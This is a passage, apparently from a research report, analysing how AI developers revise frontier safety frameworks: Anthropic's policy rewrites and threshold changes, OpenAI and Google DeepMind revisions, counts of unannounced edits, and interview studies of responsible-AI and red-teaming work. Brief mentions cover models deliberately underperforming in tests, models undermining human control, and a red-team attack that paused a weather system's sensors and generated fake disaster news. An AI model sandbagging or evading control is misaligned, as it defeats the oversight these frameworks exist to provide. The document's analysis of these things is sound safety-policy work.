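| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
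| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply similar protections to more kinds of use, and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near the second-highest level on RAND's scale |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Log and monitor all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research and test the models' alignment | Make a strong argument that no user, thief or insider could cause a catastrophe with the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

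Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row. It doesn't say this about the other two, and it says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. The third row would require controls on insiders, including the chief executive.

Anthropic has kept its old promise to pause, but in a narrower form. It will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises only a significant effort to catch up. None of these commitments covers a close race against careless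 competitors, which is the situation that worried Anthropic when it wrote them.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these nonbinding targets and promises to grade its own progress towards them. One fairly demanding goal is for its own red-teaming to find more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Another goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security, which Anthropic reported achieving within six weeks. A company can launch a project without making anything more secure, so meeting this goal told readers little, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed ones. Anthropic may change any of the goals, but says it will try to avoid making them easier just because it missed them.

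The other addition was the risk report, in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose, given their abilities and safeguards. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. The company must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. This is a useful check on using competitors as an excuse, although all the approvers are part of the company's own governance.

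### The argument over the rewrite

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as the end of a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would have stopped training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, saying it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer also reported that Anthropic had removed explicit references to pausing. This slightly overstates the change because the policy still contained delay clauses, although the unconditional promise had been removed.

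The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and found almost nothing in it that would bind the company. Since Anthropic can change the text at any time and mostly promises to make strong arguments, outsiders have to trust its judgement. He also argued from the two columns that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep the industry safe, then by Anthropic's own reasoning a company that does less isn't doing enough.

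Anthropic replies with Karnofsky's 2024 objection about careless competitors, and adds that a careful company that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but it depends on facts that Anthropic did not have to establish before changing the policy. Anthropic wrote that the situation had not yet arisen and that it was preparing for it.

Karnofsky defends the rewrite by arguing that the threat of a pause distorted judgements about the thresholds, an argument that does not depend on competitors. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, also accept the weaker policy, with regrets. The critics and defenders disagree most about what would have happened under the old policy. If Anthropic would have paused, the rewrite gave up an important protection. If it would have decided that an ambiguous result fell short of the threshold, the old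 promise mainly made its tests less trustworthy. The events of November 2026 are some evidence about which it would have done.

### Redefining a threshold and then meeting it

Anthropic published four more versions by July 2026. In version 3.2, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to match the threat more closely. But most of the difficulty was with the threshold for automated AI research.

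Version 3.0 described AI doubling the rate of progress, which readers could interpret as doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the improvement in the models. Version 3.1 settled on the second meaning. The two can be far apart, because twice as much research work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows by a factor of

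3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and growth multiplies from year to year, so effective compute would have to grow by a factor of

9 × 9 = 81

Version 3.4 also excluded cases in which AI tools only keep progress steady. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace, the tools have doubled it compared with what would have happened without them, but the models are improving no faster than before. To meet the threshold through faster progress, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

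Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might stay steady. That reasoning makes sense, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date on which the August risk report assessed the company's models. In that report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Because 1.97 is so close to two, a minor change in the definition or the data could decide the result.

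On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market listing to disclose that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not believe the model met the threshold but was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows a determination based on expected progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

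This gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Nine months after Anthropic removed the automatic pause, it declared that it had met its most consequential threshold, without waiting for a model that clearly proved it had. There are other possible explanations, though. Five days before the declaration, METR had published its finding that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold, and companies can face lawsuits if they mislead investors in a prospectus. The declaration also had much less serious consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under a rule that required a pause.

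Its practical effect was less clear. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, described Anthropic as having activated part of its policy just before the listing. Under version 3.4, the threshold calls for the monitoring, security research and alignment tests in the third row of the table. The clause about delaying while in the lead could also apply, since it covers models that Anthropic is about to develop. But Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which would be hard to find because, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

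### The delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said the company was delaying to meet a higher standard of safety, not because of an incident. The company wanted more time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend.

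Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei thought that number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The number is still striking for a company that had been running its ASL-3 security standard for 18 months, though it doesn't show how many of the issues an attacker could have used.

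The company also held back finished models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* gave a narrower account, in which Anthropic postponed the general release of some models that had not met its standards, limited internal use of one model during testing and continued its smaller research projects.

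These steps count against the strongest version of the critics' case. After giving up its unconditional promise to pause, Anthropic still delayed a major training run by six weeks, a substantial part of a lead that may last only a few months. In version 3.1, the company had made explicit that it could pause even when the policy did not require it. But the delay wasn't an if-then commitment. Amodei presented it as a proactive choice and said the company would extend it if he and his colleagues were not satisfied with their progress by January, a condition that nobody outside the company can check.

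Anthropic also chose a much shorter waiting period for itself than the one Amodei wants the law to require. He proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days after building a significantly more capable model before using it for research on improving future models. Anthropic will try 14 days and may lengthen the period later. This is consistent with the policy's split between what one company will do and what it recommends for everyone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due in the same month as the postponed training run.

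### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and models' ability to act autonomously. OpenAI scored a model as low, medium, high or critical on each risk, both before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI planned to run the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, a lower threshold than the fourfold increase in Anthropic's rule.

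OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed the Low and Medium levels. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The revision mostly changed what the rating measures rather than loosening the rules, although OpenAI can now release a model rated High. In 2023, the rating took safeguards into account, so OpenAI could release a dangerous model if good filters brought its score down to Medium. The new rating describes the model's ability, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. This seems clearer, since a filter can fail without the underlying ability changing.

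OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle the subject through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It stopped tracking general autonomy as a category with its own thresholds, but added a category for AI self-improvement and put several less developed concerns, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests, on a list for further research. Concentrating on fewer risks may make the tests better, but a model's persuasion score could no longer stop its release.

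The most disputed addition was a clause saying that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders could easily verify the public acknowledgement, but the other conditions depend on OpenAI's judgement when it would like to match a competitor's new release.

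Anthropic had moved in the same direction in stages. In version 1.0 of its policy, it envisioned loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2.0, it could loosen them if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Version 3.0 turned the strictest measures into recommendations, so Anthropic no longer needed an exception. OpenAI kept its requirements but added a clause that lets it depart from them. A critic could reasonably say that both changes weakened the policies, but OpenAI's version, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, at least requires it to announce when it uses the clause.

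### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. For each area, it defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company aimed to test models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of further training on an existing model. The framework described possible safeguards at several strengths but did not assign a particular strength to each critical level.

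Version 2.0, in February 2025, went further by recommending a security level for each critical capability. It also began to address the possibility of a model deliberately undermining human control. Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since protecting one company's models does little good if equally capable ones are easy to steal elsewhere. This made part of its framework conditional on competitors a year before Anthropic's rewrite.

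In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a critical level for harmful manipulation, meaning models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. The two companies had access to much of the same research but reached opposite decisions about whether the risk belonged in a safety framework, and there was no shared standard for judging which was right. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company, where a model that accelerates AI research could do harm before any public release.

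Version 3.1, in April 2026, added earlier warning levels. These respond to the risk that, with a single threshold, a developer may learn that a model is dangerous only when it should already have the safeguards in place. Anthropic similarly wrote in its own policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might sensibly trigger less demanding safeguards. Extra levels give a company more time, but its testers may be just as unsure whether a model has reached the first one.

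### What the companies' own accounts leave out

Anthropic found its four shortfalls of October 2024 by reviewing its own work. It deserves credit for publishing them, since they were embarrassing and most outsiders would never have learned of them otherwise. But a company can report only the failures it notices, so readers can't tell how many problems the review missed. They also can't tell how Anthropic compares with companies that published no such list, which may have complied better or looked less carefully.

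A company can describe the same edit differently in different places. When Anthropic clarified the research threshold in version 3.1, it wrote on its website that the change did not significantly affect the substance of the policy. In the policy's own changelog, Anthropic also plays down the edit but admits that it "involves some substantive changes". The difference is small and may only reflect two people summarising the same edit. Still, readers who want to know how a rule has changed should compare the rules and treat the company's summary as a guide to what it thinks is important.

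Judgements about risk are harder to check than edits, because the evidence is usually private. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers who had seen the private version of the August report agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. They thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not by then. The reviewers also found that the public version understated the acceleration. The disagreement was over a close case and did not expose a falsehood, but readers of the public report alone could not have known how close it was.

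METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, so readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right that the details could speed up other developers, publishing the evidence would add to the danger it describes. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the public has no way to separate the commercial reason from the safety one.

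A company's statements are more convincing when they count against it, as two of Anthropic's did in 2026. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened, even though it had defined the threshold, held all the data and spent much of the year revising how it measured progress.

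## What outside readers find when they measure the policies

Readers can compare the old and new versions of a policy instead of relying on the company's account of what changed. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including edits the companies did not announce. Finding out how common unannounced edits are, and whether companies announce some kinds of change less often than others, also requires counting the announced changes. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, did this in September 2026.

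### Counting unannounced changes

Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Nine of the files were replacements that a company had uploaded without changing the version label. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had published more than one labelled version.

Zhu traced 710 commitments, defined as any statement that the company follows or will follow a practice, whether it says "must" or only "may". A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly the company binds itself, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a promise at the same strength is not. A change that makes a commitment stricter in one way and looser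 in another counts as a weakening under the study's rules.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a "High" risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so that change counted as *announced*. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it updates its framework, but did not say that its scheduled discussions of improvements had gone from every six months to every twelve, so that change counted as *partially announced*. OpenAI did not mention in its changelog that it had weakened a promise to give outside researchers and governments access to its models, so that change counted as *silent*.

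If *A*, *P* and *S* are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, the two silent revision rates are:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

lenient rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

Zhu could calculate these rates for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of any revision. Out of every 100 material changes in the eight pairs, companies announced about 36, partially announced 34 and did not announce 30 at all. The strict rate is therefore 64% (30 + 34), and the lenient rate is 30%.

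The strict rate is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a company's account. Microsoft's note gave readers a reason to look at the schedule, but someone who read only the note could have thought the discussions would become more frequent. Both rates depend on how finely the coder divides the text, because companies tend to describe changes by theme. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

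Companies that wrote longer explanations did not clearly announce a larger share of their changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was about 14,000 words long, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were unannounced or only partially announced. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, though eight pairs are too few to establish a pattern. Google DeepMind had the lowest rate, 48%, for its 2026 revision, and Microsoft had the highest, 86%.

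A redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked, avoids most of this problem. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline showed all five material changes. Anthropic did not clearly announce two of them in its written notes. But a redline marks trivial edits the same way as important ones, so Zhu recommends that developers also list each material change and say whether it makes the commitment stricter or looser.

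### Which way the rules move

In Zhu's analysis, 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. The share stays between 67% and 78% when Zhu leaves out any one developer, so the result does not depend on a single company.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that the developers added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings are only about 48% of all material changes. But a count gives each commitment the same weight, and a new commitment to publish a list of goals doesn't make up for the loss of a commitment to pause training. The 75% is good evidence that developers usually loosen an existing commitment when they change it, but it does not establish that the frameworks as a whole have become weaker.

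Companies were also less clear about the changes that loosened their rules:

| Kind of change | Changes with a company account | Silent or partially announced (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 130 (70%) | 61 (33%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) | 16 (30%) |
| Added | 151 | 94 (62%) | 41 (27%) |
| All | 392 | 252 (64%) | 118 (30%) |

On the strict measure, the gap between weakenings and strengthenings is 18 percentage points. A standard test finds that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, but it treats the changes as independent, although one person may write the notes for dozens of them. The same gap appears within seven of the eight pairs, which is reassuring, but some of those seven include only two or four strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the gap almost disappears. Companies mentioned weakened rules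 about as often as strengthened ones, but were less likely to make clear how the weakened ones had changed.

### How far to trust the count

A Claude model helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Three repeat runs by the same model produced some different codes, so Zhu re-examined 249 rows and had fresh copies of the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers. After these checks, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, which shows that the lenient rate is much more sensitive to the coder's judgement.

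No second human coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 and agreed with Zhu almost completely about which changes were material. They agreed less about whether a company had announced a change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction.

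Using Claude as a coder also creates a conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes Claude and Anthropic's two policy revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes. Without those revisions the strict rate would be 66%, so the main result doesn't depend on how Claude coded them. A similar bias towards all developers, or an error in the rules that every coder followed, would be harder to detect. Independent human coding would help, and Zhu has published the materials for it.

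Even a perfect count would not show which changes were mistakes. A coder following these rules would record a weakening when Anthropic dropped its unworkable sixfold safety buffer, though dropping it may have been the kind of correction that learning from experience requires. The silent revision rate is still useful because readers can judge whether a correction was justified only if they know it happened.

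Zhu thinks structural secrecy explains why the notes describe themes but miss individual commitments, while decoupling better explains why companies are less clear when they weaken a commitment. The evidence for decoupling is fairly weak, though. On the lenient measure, the notes omit looser and stricter rules at nearly the same rate, as structural secrecy predicts.

### Scoring what the frameworks promise

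A company could announce every change to its framework even if the framework promised very little. To judge the promises themselves, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest standard, and a commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider".

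The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion. Companies could write much better frameworks without waiting for new research, at least by this standard.

Companies could gain most from copying one another in governance, where the best answers from all the frameworks combined would score 75% and the median is 20%. They can also borrow committees, audits and risk officers from older industries. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, but eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

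Copying the best answers would help less with risk analysis, where together they score only 39%. No framework scored above 10% for stating what probability and severity of harm the company would accept. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No framework scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on how often safeguards against misuse may fail, either. A developer that attacks its own filter 300 times without success can estimate the failure rate, but it needs a limit to judge whether that rate is acceptable.

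All twelve frameworks also scored between 0% and 10% for committing to look for new kinds of risk before release, and all scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, so a low score partly reflects how new the field is. They work for SaferAI, a research organisation, and three of them helped write the risk-management proposal behind the criteria. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind each score so that others can check them. A more basic limit is that the scores measure only whether a framework describes a process, so a company could set a precise threshold much too high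 and still score well.

A score also applies to only one version of a policy. Stelling and colleagues gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy 100% for the frequency of its tests, because it set both a time interval and a trigger based on effective compute. Version 3.0 dropped the compute trigger, and Zhu found that Anthropic's announcement gave the new schedule for risk reports without mentioning that change. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. It replaced that rule in July 2026, so both scores are now out of date.

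Scoring each new version would help, but a company could remove a firm promise about testing, add several paragraphs about committees and end up with the same total score. Outsiders also need to track the individual commitments, or they will treat whatever remains after each revision as the normal standard.

### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications for evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion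 with their co-authors.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Scores were especially low for protecting model weights, where at least ten of the sixteen companies got zero. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this category, 17% and 23%, because they list Palantir, a data-analysis company, at zero in one place and at full marks in another.

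A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may protect its model weights well and have good reasons not to describe how, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies without models that generate audio or images received full marks. Meta earned a point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

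The study also can't show what the commitments changed, because it has no record of what the companies would have done without them. Some of the practices, such as reporting what a new model can do, are also good marketing, so companies might have adopted them anyway. All sixteen companies reported what their new models can do, but none met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology.

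Outsiders can measure openness more directly, because disclosures are public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

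The earlier score of 58 is not directly comparable with the later, lower one, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Among companies in both editions, Amazon lost 2 points and Anthropic 5, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. The evidence of a decline is firmer where a company stopped publishing something it had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

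Two of Wan and colleagues' findings bear directly on safety tests. Companies usually publish results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. And no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its test questions. A model may score well only because it has already seen the questions, so this omission makes published results hard to interpret.

A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. IBM had the highest transparency score but only 53% on the White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest on those commitments but was in a middle group that averaged 36 for transparency. Companies that wrote their own reports for the transparency index scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures the effort they put into taking part.

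The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers more of what companies do, with 33 indicators in six domains. It rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues score Meta slightly higher, at 21% to 20%. They attribute the difference mainly to scope. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring released models, while broader assessments also give credit for safety research and for published reports on individual models. A broad index can therefore recognise good work that a company never promised to do, though the company is free to stop that work.

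Broken promises to publish information are the easiest for outsiders to catch. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests. A draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's performance on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final version, published that August, omitted those thresholds. xAI did not explain the revision, so readers can't tell whether it removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

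## What practitioners and experts report

A published framework doesn't show whether a company's staff follow it or what they do about harms it doesn't mention, so researchers have mostly asked the staff. According to the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies have become more organised about responsible AI since 2019, but the people who do the work still lack time, training and authority.

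### How the review was done

Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer-science databases by keyword. They then searched databases for other disciplines, such as PubMed for biomedical research, but read only the first 300 results for each query there. They followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, that collected evidence directly from people who work on AI in companies.

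Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26, with some overlap, but only two studies used controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of what practitioners say about their work, but much weaker evidence of whether that work protects anyone. It also provides little evidence about Asia, because only nine papers included participants from there. The review is inconsistent about the share of papers with American participants, giving about 80% in one passage and 38% in another.

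Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which developed Fairlearn, one of the fairness toolkits whose growing use they describe. All nine had also written papers that met their own criteria. They don't seem to have favored the industry, though, since many of their findings are unflattering to it.

### What has improved

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their jobs. Teams that tested for bias often did so because one colleague kept pushing for it, or because the public had already complained. Some practitioners had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases themselves.

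Since 2023, more interviewees have described specialist jobs, regular procedures for fairness testing, and open-source toolkits that they adapt to their own products. More teams also document how they built and tested a system, and some employers now include this documentation in staff performance targets.

Most of the evidence for this trend compares different people who answered different questions. For example, a larger share of respondents called fairness important in Oldfield's 2024 survey than in *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), an early study with 35 interviewees from ten large companies and a survey of 267 practitioners. Oldfield's respondents may have included more people who already cared about the subject. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously,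 although they may have learned by 2023 what they were supposed to say about it.

The improvement is also uneven. One participant in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) told the interviewer it was the "first time I hear about fairness". Only a few participants used measures designed for fairness. The rest split almost evenly between those who measured fairness little or not at all and those who relied on ordinary performance scores. An ordinary score can hide poor results for a minority. For example, a system that is right for 95% of a majority of 900 users and 60% of a minority of 100 is right 91.5% of the time overall.

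### What has not

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the expertise for responsible-AI work, including some who do that work as their job. In a 2022 study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to defend the model. A toolkit with many metrics also gives a team more chances to find one that makes its model look fair, so wider use of toolkits isn't necessarily progress.

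Lack of support from employers comes up just as often, again in more than 120 papers. Product teams usually set the deadlines and budgets, so the people testing for bias or privacy problems may have time only for a superficial check. Managers often resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups struggle most, since they may run out of money before anyone does any testing.

More than 100 papers describe tools and guidelines that are too general for specific applications. An AI system in a hospital has to fit clinical guidelines, while a lender has to work with legal definitions of discrimination and limits on collecting demographic data. Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 executives and found that companies struggled to apply published guidelines because they didn't match the stages of product development. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something for a particular application,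 industry or stage of development.

Companies have started to involve users, but mostly to find faults in finished features. This leaves practitioners to decide which harms matter, and their priorities differ from the public's. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2022 that practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public was more likely to put safety and privacy first.

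These totals count the papers that mention a problem, so they don't show how many companies have it. Asking people about challenges also prompts them to report some. Still, researchers have reported the same few obstacles for six years across many industries, so at least some of them are probably real.

### Choosing a measure when nobody agrees on one

Practitioners who want to measure a harm properly can find that published tests don't help. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) draws on interviews with 12 people whose job was to check systems built on language models for representational harms, such as stereotyping or demeaning a social group. They worked on products such as search engines, chatbots and content moderation tools. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier paper from the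 project, says the researchers held the hour-long interviews between June and August 2024 and asked each person to talk through a real example.

The practitioners wanted to use publicly available tests but often couldn't, partly because people disagree about what counts as demeaning, and the answer can change with the language, culture and product. If no public test fits, a team can skip the measurement or invent its own test. Inventing one is probably better for the product, but outsiders may not understand the result and can't compare it with another company's. Capability thresholds in safety frameworks have the same problem.

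Teams that build recommender systems, which select the songs, posts or products a user sees, have too many measures of fairness. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022) notes that academics have proposed dozens but offer little guidance on choosing one. The choice of measure can reverse the result. For example, if a music service recommends 100 songs, half of them by women, but puts only songs by men in the top ten, the list is balanced when the team measures all 100 places and unbalanced when it measures only the ten that most listeners will look at.

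In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), practitioners at large technology companies said they made this kind of choice without a settled definition of fairness. One said that "each module of my recommender system requires different debiasing". For example, debiasing might mean stopping popular items from becoming ever more popular in one module and giving different groups of users equally good recommendations in another. Some practitioners had no time to look for existing metrics. Half had trouble reusing metrics their colleagues had developed, and people who wanted to document their own work didn't know how much detail to include. When teams can't use one another's metrics, a company may repeat the same trial and error without building on what it learned before.

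### Red-teaming under a deadline

The most detailed account of what happens to an unwelcome finding comes from China. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who did red-teaming for generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Eleven said that red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes happened just before release. This is Collingridge's dilemma for a single product, because a serious finding at that stage means expensive changes and perhaps a missed launch.

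One interviewee, who worked for an outside red-teaming company, had tested weather-prediction software. His team found a way to pause the sensors that supplied the AI system. The team also generated fake news of weather disasters. Managers initially liked the fake news and thought an entertaining version could promote the product on social media. Once they understood what the attacks implied, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the staff who defend the system. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which was in the system's basic design.

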